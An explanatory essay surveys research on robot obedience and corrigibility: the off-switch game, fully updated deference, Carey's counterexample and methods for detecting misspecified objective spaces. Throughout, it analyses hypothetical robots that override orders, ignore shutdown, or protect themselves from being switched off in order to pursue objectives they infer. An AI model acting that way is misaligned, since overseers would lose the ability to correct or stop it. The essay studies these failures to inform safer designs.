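Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that receive an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage as the expected reward from its action minus the expected reward from the action the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never improve on the human's judgement.

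Some disobedience is useful. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident. If the robot's model is correct, the best policy never has a negative autonomy advantage, and it means always obeying only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot gradually learns what she wants, until it obeys only when what she orders is the best available action. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's independence, but the longer it takes to learn.

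In the paper's model, each action has a list of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and then takes the action that is best under its estimate. It can therefore follow an order only if some choice of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Otherwise, it disobeys the order every time.

Such orders can be ordinary. Suppose a robot can turn the heating down by a degree, leave it alone or turn it up by a degree, and every candidate assigns an extra degree some fixed value, positive or negative. Turning the heating up is best if that value is positive and turning it down is best if it is negative, so leaving it alone is never best. A person who is comfortable at 20 degrees will tell the robot to leave the heating alone, and no candidate describes her. The same problem arises whenever the reward is a weighted sum of this kind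 and the robot can take either an action or its exact opposite, because one of the two is always at least as good as doing nothing.

The proof covers robots whose estimate is one of their candidates. A robot that averages over a short list of candidates may choose a compromise that isn't the best choice under any of them. In the heating example, averaging doesn't help, because the average of several fixed amounts is another fixed amount.

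Milli and colleagues then simulated what happens when the robot has the wrong list of features. In each run, they drew the human's weights for 10 features at random, and at every step they offered 10 actions with random features. The simulated human was noisily rational. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes her past orders most probable.

| Robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
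|---|---|---|
| Correct | Falls as the robot learns, until it follows only the best orders | Positive, and rises to the maximum |
| Some missing | Lower than with the correct features | Can be negative |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher than with the correct features | Positive, and still reaches the maximum |

A negative advantage means that the human would have been better off with a robot that did as she said. The pattern probably arises because a robot with more weights to adjust can find more ways to explain an order, while a robot with too few has to treat more orders as mistakes. The simulation was also mild in that it drew the features independently, so a missing feature mostly looked like random error. If quiet hotel rooms also tend to be expensive, a robot that doesn't consider quietness will also misjudge how its user feels about price.

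Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the human's preferences. When the human is noisily rational, the maximum-likelihood robot follows her first order if any weights within a set size limit can explain it. A Bayesian robot may not, since its prior can outweigh a single order. The maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way if it is wrong about how reliable she is. Her reliability multiplies every reward in the noisily rational formula, so a wrong figure rescales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. For a Bayesian robot, a wrong figure changes how much her orders count against the prior. The Bayesian robot, which would be best with a perfect model, can therefore be more fragile when the model is imperfect. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now, and they propose a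 test that might help a robot detect missing features.

### When a veto looks like a mistake

Even a robot that thinks its action might be bad can have reason not to ask. Neth makes Rob, the assistant considering an expensive hotel for Alice, more confident than before. Rob now treats every value for the booking from −10 to 90 as equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers were always right, asking would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

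Suppose instead that her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not she would like the hotel. She might misspeak, Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving it or herself. Then

$$\text{value of deferring} = 0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. With a human error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, and Rob books without asking.

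Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it didn't have to obey her. If she refuses and her error rate is 2%, Rob calculates a 15.5% chance that she would like the hotel. Multiplying that chance by an average gain of 45 and subtracting the expected loss gives booking an expected value of 2.8, so Rob books anyway. Rob therefore expects a value of 40 whether or not it hears her answer.

With Rob's original beliefs, from −40 to 60, the result is quite different. Deferring is then worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$ and booking is worth 10, so asking pays until her error rate reaches about 31%. For any action that the robot would otherwise take, the general rule is

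$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{\text{expected loss that a correct veto would avoid}}{\text{that loss} + \text{expected gain from the action}}$$

where the expected loss is the probability that the action is bad times its average loss, and the expected gain is the probability that it is good times its average gain. In the confident case these are 0.5 and 40.5. In the original case they are 8 and 18. The tolerable error rate depends on how bad the robot thinks things could be, so it is only as good as the robot's beliefs.

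Neth grants that it can be reasonable for a robot to overrule someone who is probably mistaken, if the robot has a sensible prior. But a robot with a strange prior overrules people by the same calculation. Designers turned to robots that are uncertain about the reward function because they couldn't write down the right one, and the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

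A designer could also make the robot believe that people never give misleading answers. Neth doubts that this would work for an advanced system, which needs a realistic picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the assumptions behind the off-switch result, points out that such a robot would take every mistaken approval at face value. If Alice approved a plan without noticing its harmful side effects, the robot would conclude that she wanted them.

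Neth replies that even if such failures are rare, a single one may be irreversible. Russell imagined a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and a robot confident enough in such a plan would carry it out without asking. Neth also sees no reason to expect such failures to be extremely rare, since people often misstate what they want. Neth's other argument, that some cautious agents would rather not receive information, doesn't depend on misleading answers.

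Misspecification makes these problems worse because it creates false confidence. The robot arm that carries coffee put the odds at about a million to one that a person wanted her cup low, although she didn't care. If carrying the cup low is worth 1 when the robot is right and −1 when it is wrong, then under the rule above the arm should ask only if the person errs less than about once in a million times. No real person is that reliable, so the arm has no reason to ask.

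The human may be able to object without being asked. If the robot takes her to be wrong 1% of the time, each objection multiplies the odds against its favourite candidate by 99, so three in a row reduce odds of a million to one in that candidate's favour to about even. This assumes that the robot treats her mistakes as independent. If it thinks she may have a settled misconception, the second and third objections add little evidence. In Carey's game even a thousand objections would have no effect, because the order is wrong under every candidate. Objections can move the robot from one candidate on its list to another, but not to one that is missing, so the coffee drinker can at most convince the arm that she wants her cup high.

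A missing feature can also make a person seem less reliable than she is. Suppose Rob estimates Alice's error rate from her record, and she has refused one in five of the rooms that Rob's candidates rate as good. She was right each time because the rooms had street noise, but none of the candidates includes noise, so Rob concludes that she wrongly refuses 20% of good rooms. With its confident beliefs, Rob then values asking at 32.4 and booking at 40, so it stops asking about the rooms it is surest of. With its original beliefs, it values asking at 14.4 and booking at 10, so it still asks about the doubtful ones.

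### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that switches itself off loses no later chance to be useful. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two actions to choose from. The robot proposes the first action, and a perfectly rational human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but the second might still prove useful in the remaining 99 rounds. Although neither the robot nor the human has made a mistake, the robot ignores the order, does nothing for the moment, and proposes the second action in the next round.

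The essay proposes letting the human say "wait" as well as "switch off". A shutdown order then means that she sees no use for the second action either, so the robot has no reason to stay on. The essay also notes that its robots' disobedience is fairly mild, because they usually pause or seek more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument about robots that can keep learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with a robot that has three candidate objectives, each with probability one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The robot starts to pursue the first objective and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It infers that the first objective is wrong and assigns the other two probability one half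 each.

Suppose the robot would score 100 by pursuing the right objective and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. A compromise between the two remaining objectives would score 50 whichever is right. The programmers know the right objective but are less capable, and would score 60 without the robot. If the robot can only guess, compromise or switch off, it should switch off, since 60 is more than 50. This is the usual case for deference, and it holds even though the programmers are much worse than the robot at getting what they want.

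But the robot can also avoid being switched off, watch the programmers until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that objective itself. This is worth 100. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it gains nothing by deferring. Because it can foresee this from the start, it has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

Making the objective impossible to learn doesn't restore the robot's incentive to defer. The robot had a reason to defer to the programmers because they would act differently depending on which objective was right, but that means it can learn the right objective by watching them. If they would act the same way in both cases, their behaviour is no better suited to one objective than to the other, and the robot can probably find a compromise that beats it. If nothing could ever reveal the right objective, the robot would average over the candidates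 and pursue the average as if it were a fixed objective.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that none of this is a problem if the robot learns the truth. In the example, people end up with 100 instead of 60. A robot that knows what its user wants, all things considered, overrules her only when she would otherwise act against her own wishes. It also has good reason to learn thoroughly before it acts. If it expects to be useful for a billion years, a thousand years on one important question is only a millionth of that time. Arbital accepts that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right values, they could let the robot improve itself as fast as it liked, and many of the usual precautions would follow from its own understanding of the situation.

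Deference fails when the robot's hypotheses about human preferences exclude the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) When people try to switch the robot off, it asks for their favourite colour, they say red, and it makes red paperclips. The robot asked sincerely and learned the correct answer, but it was uncertain only about the colour, so nothing people said could count as evidence against paperclips.

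A fully updated robot of this kind has watched people long enough to predict their objections, and it has already explained them in the only ways its candidate objectives allow, for example as human error. In the numerical example, the robot expects 100 from its plan, but that figure comes from its best remaining candidate. The plan's true value to the programmers could be well below the 60 they would have achieved without it, or even below zero. The robot cannot calculate this value because it assigns the true objective zero probability.

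A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also blames errors in the robot's model. The commenter says that an irrational human causes little trouble if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior covers her values, and that the damage in the fully updated case comes from a failure of one of these conditions.

This is also why Yudkowsky doesn't think more uncertainty of the same kind would help. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, a designer would really want a robot that accepts that its whole formula for learning from people may be wrong. But once the designer writes this doubt down as more candidates with probabilities, the robot averages over those too, updates on the evidence and trusts the result. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* compares the required state of mind to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, who predicts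 people very accurately, has told a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. Similarly, the robot would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its objective would be mistaken, even after allowing for that belief, and that switching off was the one safe exception. Nobody has yet turned this comparison into a working design.

### The case for assistance games

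Russell has proposed uncertainty about objectives as a new basis for AI in general, arguing that it makes machines more robust, controllable and deferential. He gave several answers to Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published.

Russell's main answer is that the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior. The robot could become certain that people want paperclips in one of three colours only if someone had given every other possibility zero probability. A robot that starts from a broad prior narrows it down gradually, and meanwhile acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing.

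Russell also questions the option of staying on to learn, because staying on is itself an action that the robot can propose like any other. If staying on would use scarce resources or block a railway line, people may object, and the robot then has the usual reason to let them decide. If staying on is certain to be harmless, people don't need to stop the robot. Yudkowsky answers that the robot stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain, and that it can plan for that moment in advance. Russell's point applies to the period of observation, but the robot's plan also includes what it will do afterwards, when it no longer expects to learn anything from people's answers.

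Astral Codex Ten argued that a robot whose objective was off by 0.1% would resist shutdown just as a robot built to make paperclips would. Russell replies that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1% different, a robot that pursues that objective will give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. That is probably far more than they would achieve without help.

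Both points can be right, because one concerns obedience and the other concerns results. But Russell's version measures the difference by what people end up with, which no designer can do beforehand. An objective can look almost perfect by other measures, such as how many features it includes or how often it agrees with people, and still be disastrous to pursue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that leaving out a single attribute can lead to disaster if that attribute can fall far enough. Cross and colleagues showed that an objective can agree with a person's in nearly every case and still rank the worst outcome first. A small error is safest when the best outcome under the wrong objective is also close to the best under the true one. Arbital lists this among the cases in which a difference in values need not lead to conflict, along with robots that have limited tasks and robots that would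 lose more than they gained by resisting.

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic about the size of the error. He thinks that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would end up, even after seeing all the evidence, so far from human values that pursuing the result would destroy everything people care about. Neither he nor Russell offers a proof. Learning roughly what people want seems easier than this suggests. For example, people give overwhelming evidence that they don't want to be killed, and a hypothesis space would have to be very odd to exclude that preference. Less obvious preferences, which people reveal only through small choices, are much easier to get wrong.

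Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps to have a robot learn values instead of writing them down for it. One objection, raised on Astral Codex Ten, was that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to write the rules for learning. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody could guess the answer, but a person can write down a method and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he objects that the method offers no protection if it contains a mistake, because a robot running the faulty version won't let anyone correct it.

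This objection also applies to a more modest defence, which treats assistance games as a stopgap. On this view, the model of the human only has to be good enough for current robots, and researchers can improve it as robots become more capable. But the robot would have to accept a new hypothesis space when people offer one. Arbital argues that by default it wouldn't, for the same reason that a robot with a fixed objective resists a new one. It would judge the change by the candidate objectives it has now, and conclude that a robot with different candidates would pursue the wrong things. So the stopgap works only while people can still replace the model without the robot's consent, or while resisting isn't worth the effort to the robot.

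Some failures of deference come from how the robot interprets people, and a better interpretation can fix them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one more to place. The person wants either both new blocks at the side of the stack, or one at the side and one on top, in either order.

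Suppose she wants both blocks at the side. The robot gives this plan a probability of 20% and gives 80% to a second plan, with one block at the side and one on top. A standard robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Under that assumption, someone with the first plan would always put her block at the side, and someone with the second would do so half the time. If she puts her block at the side, the probability of the first plan rises only to 33%, and the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot takes this as proof of the second plan and puts its own at the side. She gets the wrong shape either way, although the right one is among the robot's candidates. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for her plan is below one third, however rational it takes her to be.

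Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative is a robot that expects the person to choose her move with its reaction in mind. A person with the second plan can place the two blocks in either order, so she loses nothing by starting with the top. A block at the side can then signal the first plan. If the person is fully rational and the robot interprets her moves this way, one move makes it certain of the right plan, as long as it gave that plan some probability at the start.

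The method relies on the person knowing the code. Someone who wants the second plan and isn't trying to signal will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this kind of robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But the code only has signals for plans the robot already considers, so a person who wants a third shape has no way to signal it.

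## Whether the robot can notice that no candidate fits

Bayes' rule only compares candidates with each other, so to tell whether any of them is right, the robot also needs a measure of how well each one explains the human's behavior. The noisily rational model already contains one, the reliability number $\beta$, which designers usually fix in advance but the robot can instead estimate for each candidate. The human will look fairly reliable under her true objective if it is on the list, but will tend to look careless under every candidate if it isn't. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that a robot should treat low estimates across all candidates as a sign that its list may be missing the true objective.

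### Estimating the objective and the confidence together

In this scheme, the robot gives a probability to every pair of a candidate $\theta$ and a value of $\beta$. When the human does something, $u$, the robot updates all the pairs at once:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $b$ is the belief before the action and $b'$ the belief after it. At $\beta = 0$, the model predicts random behaviour under every candidate. An action that looks random under all of them therefore shifts probability towards low values of $\beta$ and leaves the robot's belief about the objective almost unchanged. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), adds the condition that the weights in every candidate must have the same overall size. Otherwise,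 doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave the predictions unchanged, so a low $\beta$ could reflect large weights instead of a poor fit.

The coffee-carrying robot becomes much less confident about what the person wants if it can also revise its estimate of her reliability, $\beta$. With $\beta$ fixed, 30 downward pushes out of 50 gave odds of about a million to one that she wanted the cup low. If the robot can revise $\beta$, its best explanation is that she wants the cup low but pushes it down only 60% of the time instead of 80%, which takes a $\beta$ about 0.29 times the original. Each push then changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4, and the odds end at about 58 to 1. This explanation also makes the observed pushes only 2.7 times as likely as random pushing would.

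This helps only for a while. After 500 pushes in the same proportions, the odds would exceed $10^{17}$ to one, because the slight downward tendency is real and the robot has no other explanation for it. To do better, the robot has to look at more than whether the cup went up or down.

### Reading relevance from effort

The 2018 method also uses the force and direction of the person's push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down, while someone who wants it away from her body will push outwards. If the outward push also lowers the cup, she will have spent far more effort than lowering it required.

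1. It measures the push $u$, a list of turning forces with one entry for each joint.
2. It works out how the push would bend the rest of its planned path, and what features the bent path would have, such as the cup's height above the table.
3. It searches for the weakest push, $u^*$, that would have produced the same features.
4. It estimates $\beta$ from the difference in effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

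Here $k$ is the number of entries in the list. The formula gives the $\beta$ that makes the observed push most probable, assuming the person first chooses the features she wants and then tries to get them with little effort.

Suppose a robot has a seven-joint arm, and lowering the cup by a certain amount takes a push of strength 3 straight down. A push of strength 3.2 almost straight down gives an estimate of about 2.8. A sideways shove of strength 10 that happens to lower the cup by the same amount gives about 0.04. The calculation doesn't involve $\theta$, so the robot can do it during the task, whereas updating the full joint belief would take too long when the weights can take any value.

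The robot still has to know which estimates are low. Bobu and colleagues call a push relevant if the person meant to correct a feature that the robot knows about. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution of $\hat\beta$ to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones. From these, the robot calculates the probability that a new push is relevant. It then changes its weights by

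$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\, (\Phi_{\text{bent}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the features of a path, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $w$ is the probability that the push was relevant, given $\hat\beta$ and the change in the features. The weights are costs, so a push that lowers the cup makes height more costly. The standard method is the special case in which $w$ is always 1. If $w$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

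### Two studies with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to each correct a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. The corrections were meant to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person's body, or its angle. The robot didn't learn from them. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been if the robot had known about some of these features and not others, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another.

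Relevant pushes gave significantly higher estimates ($p = 0.0017$) than irrelevant ones, whose estimates were close to zero. The estimates for relevant pushes varied widely because some people were clumsy even when they corrected something the robot knew about. Irrelevant pushes still noticeably changed the features the robot did know, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

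In the other study, also with 12 people, the robot learned during the task. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others, and its model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, then pushed the arm to correct its motion. Each participant used both the standard method and the new one without knowing how either worked. Regret here was the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the path the robot took.

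The new method significantly lowered regret when the correction concerned a feature outside the robot's hypothesis space ($p = 0.001$), but made no significant difference when the feature was inside it ($p = 0.9991$). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their reports of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods.

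This is good evidence that the method prevents one kind of harm in a simple task. But a study of 12 people could miss a small loss on relevant corrections, and ten of them had technical backgrounds. When the feature was missing, the robot stopped drawing the wrong lesson from people's corrections, but it didn't learn what they wanted.

### Demonstrations, missed alarms and false alarms

In 2020 Bobu and colleagues tried the full joint belief on demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot didn't have to compute this belief in real time, so it could compare 19 candidate weightings of efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, each at nine levels of confidence from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people showed it how to bring a cup of coffee from a shelf to the table.

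| What people tried to show | Among the robot's features? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Usually the right candidate, with high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | No clear favourite, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Sometimes high confidence that the laptop mattered |
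| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

When people started from the different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot could explain those paths well, so it did not detect a problem. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body, ignoring the laptop, and their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. With all 12 together, the robot somewhat favored the laptop candidate, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

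The table task shows the opposite error. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point of the path, so the best path immediately lowers the cup to just above the tabletop and keeps it there. People lowered the cup gradually, as they normally would when putting one down. The robot therefore judged them unreliable, even though their true objective was on its list.

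### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues test whether any candidate set of weights can explain an order. Their test relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some set of weights can explain. If inexplicable orders are rare, the robot should follow almost every first order.

The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had received. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise, it concludes that it has the wrong features and obeys every order from then on.

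In the simulations, this test improved the performance of robots with missing features and didn't hurt the performance of robots with the right ones. A Bayesian robot couldn't use the test in this form, because such a robot may reject the first order it receives even when its features are right.

The robot that controls the heating assigns a fixed value to each extra degree. If six of the ten orders are to leave the heating alone, it would have followed only four, so it will obey from then on. But the test considers each order separately. Suppose a person who likes 20 degrees orders one degree more on five cold mornings and one degree less on five warm afternoons. Each order fits some fixed value, so the robot gets a perfect score, even though no single value fits both kinds of order. Estimating $\beta$ would catch this case, since no fixed value predicts the ten orders better than chance.

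Carey gives a counterexample that is harder to repair. At each step, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. Whenever the robot decides to take this action, it takes the worse one. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better action, and the robot's model appears to predict her perfectly. The robot passes the test and takes the worse action every time from then on. If the better action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders permanently.

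Estimating $\beta$ wouldn't help here either, because every measure of fit compares the candidates with the robot's own record of what the human did, and the mistake is in that record.

### Choices that no utility function can fit

A robot can also look for contradictions among choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how economists have done this for decades. Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function of a standard kind fits a finite set of purchases exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if a chain of choices shows that someone likes bundle of goods A at least as much as bundle B, she must never buy B when A would have been cheaper.

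If a person's choices fail such a test, no candidate of this kind will fit them, including any missing from the robot's list. Passing shows only that some utility function fits the choices, and that function may not be on the list.

Reward models for chatbots have a similar test. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches one as the number of possible answers grows, so a check for cycles will almost always find one when there are many answers. Developers would then know that no reward model fits the preferences exactly, but not whether the misfit does any harm.

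Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the misfit between preferences and scores. Suppose raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds for each pair should equal the difference between the two scores, so the log odds around the cycle should add up to zero. Here they add up to $3 \ln 2$, or about 2.1, so no set of scores can match all three.

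A reward model, however, scores an internal representation of each answer, which may omit differences that raters can see. Dong and colleagues prove that the total misfit, measured by KL divergence, is the sum of the information about preferences that the representation discards and the disagreement between the scores and the preferences given the representation. A model with access only to this representation can detect only the disagreement.

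In the example, suppose the representation makes X and Z identical. Raters prefer X to Y two thirds of the time and Z to Y one third of the time, so when X and Z are treated as one answer, the comparisons with Y split evenly. Giving all three answers the same score then fits the data as represented. The model is a statistical version of Carey's robot, with no cycle or other sign in the represented data that something is wrong, even though the raters have clear preferences about every pair.

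### When misfit passes for noise

The difficulty gets worse as the hypothesis space gets richer, because an expressive space may always contain some candidate that explains a single input. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, says the method's greatest drawback is that a robot may explain an input well enough with the wrong candidate and attribute the rest to noise. The coffee arm had this problem when its hypothesis space included a full range of preferences about height, and further pushes of the same kind could never have revealed its mistake.

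More varied evidence could show the robot that no candidate fits. If the arm had moved to a position where pushing it away from the person raised the cup, she would have seemed to change her mind about height. Bobu and colleagues note that the more diverse the inputs, the less likely one wrong candidate is to explain them all, but they don't say how much data is enough. A robot that always does the task the same way may never get the evidence it needs.

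Some systems may also lose the ability to recognise a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) discusses agents that can modify how they represent the world and learn from it. Such an agent might drop a concept like consent because it contributes nothing to its reward. Corrections that involve consent would then look like noise or isolated exceptions, while the agent's ordinary performance stayed the same. Among other safeguards, the paper proposes testing how much a batch of corrections still affects the system. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent's own estimate of how well it understands people.

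### Whom the robot should doubt

A low estimate of $\beta$ can mean that the human is unreliable or that the robot's candidates are wrong, and the robot generally can't tell which from her behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour is generally not enough to infer both what she wants and how she chooses. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people choose.

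Whether a poor fit comes from human error or a missing feature may not matter much for learning, because the robot should give the correction little weight in either case. But it matters a great deal for deference. Alice's refusals of noisy rooms made her look error-prone to Rob, and a robot that reads poor fit as human error can make the same mistake about any missing feature. In Neth's example, the confident Rob values booking at 40. If Rob assumes that Alice errs 1% of the time, it values deferring at about 40.1, so it asks. If it takes a poor fit as a sign that she errs 10% of the time, it values deferring at only 36.4 and books without asking. Rob would still have deferred if it had never checked how well the candidates fitted and had kept the 1% estimate.

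So a robot can correctly detect that none of its candidates fits and become less safe as a result, because it takes the misfit as a reason to doubt the human when it should doubt the candidates.

A robot that also became less sure of its own estimate might still defer, as Rob would with its original, less confident beliefs. But the update in the 2018 method doesn't make the robot less sure. When a correction looks irrelevant, the robot keeps its existing beliefs, however confident they are. Even a robot that became less sure could only spread its belief more evenly over the candidates it has, and in Carey's game with the sign error, no mixture of those candidates would make the robot obey.

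The robot's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm. Bobu and colleagues suggest raising the alarm when the most probable value of $\beta$ is below some threshold under every candidate. They say the robot can then stop and ask for clarification, dismiss the input and carry on with its task, or plan with whatever belief it has left. Dismissing an unexplained push is reasonable when the robot is carrying a cup along a path that someone has already approved, but dismissing an unexplained order to stop is the failure that the off switch was supposed to prevent.

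Asking is safer, and newer work has made the questions more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that a feature stays fairly constant across demonstrations when people attend to it and varies widely when they neglect it. The robot compares the variation it sees with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't care about the feature. It then tells the person, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulations and a user study with a real arm, these questions helped the robot recover the right weights better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data.

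Asking the person about a feature partly resolves the ambiguity in a low $\beta$, because the answer can show whether they were indifferent to the feature or had just neglected it. But the robot chooses its questions from the features already on its list, so if the person cares about something else, it may ask about the wrong thing. Adding a new feature after an alarm is a separate problem.

The safest response in these sources, used in Milli and colleagues' test, is for the robot to stop weighing orders against its own estimate and obey until someone repairs the list. If the alarm is false, so that Rob's confident beliefs are right and Alice does err 10% of the time, obeying her loses 3.6 per booking. But suppose the alarm is right because one room in five is noisy, a noisy room is worth −45 to her, and she refuses exactly those rooms. Obeying her then gains 9 per booking compared with ignoring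 her. On these figures, Rob should obey if the alarm has more than about a 29% chance of being right.

Rob can't make this calculation itself, because none of its candidates includes noise, so obeying looks like a pure loss. The designer has to set a fixed rule for responding to an alarm, and that rule must not treat the poor fit as evidence that the human's orders are mistakes.

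## Whether a larger hypothesis space solves the problem

If a robot goes wrong because its list of candidate objectives is too short, a longer list may help, but someone or something has to supply the new candidates, and the robot needs enough evidence to choose among them. The simulations by Milli and colleagues offer some encouragement, since irrelevant extra features made their robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

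### Teaching the robot a missing feature

The most direct method is to have the person teach the robot the feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks the person for a few "feature traces" when the confidence estimate $\hat\beta$ for a correction is below a threshold. In each trace, she moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop outwards until the distance feels safe.

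A neural network then learns to give every state a number that falls along each trace. The training formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to pairs of states instead of pairs of options. A trace of 31 states contains 465 such pairs, so even a handful of traces provides many training comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it couldn't explain to learn how much the feature matters.

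When experts taught a real robot arm, this method produced rewards closer to the truth than a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Novices taught features in a simulator, and their features were good enough when the robot lacked only one, but the method no longer reliably beat the network when the robot had to build its entire reward from them. The experimenters had also told the novices which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot arm away because it makes her uneasy may not know what she is reacting to, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

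The robot must also be able to compute the new feature from what it records. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested a case where a person wants the robot's arm to stay away from a laptop only while the arm is carrying an open cup. The 2022 method received the positions of objects but not whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Other preferences can't be expressed by moving the arm, such as wanting a cup on the table to be further from the laptop.

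Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. Moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other, and every model they tried learned to avoid both places. Moving the laptop instead separated the two, and one of their models then learned nearly the right feature. But that model relies on object types and attributes that the designers wrote by hand, so it still could not represent a preference about an attribute they left out. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study.

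### Flexible functions and very large goal sets

A designer could skip the features and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the raw state of the world. Such a network can express a vast range of objectives, which are more likely to include the true one but also include many others that fit the same evidence. If someone shows the robot how to carry a cup around a laptop, she may want to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright, or move it along a curved path. These objectives all fit the demonstration but can call for different behavior in other situations, and telling them apart takes a lot of varied data.

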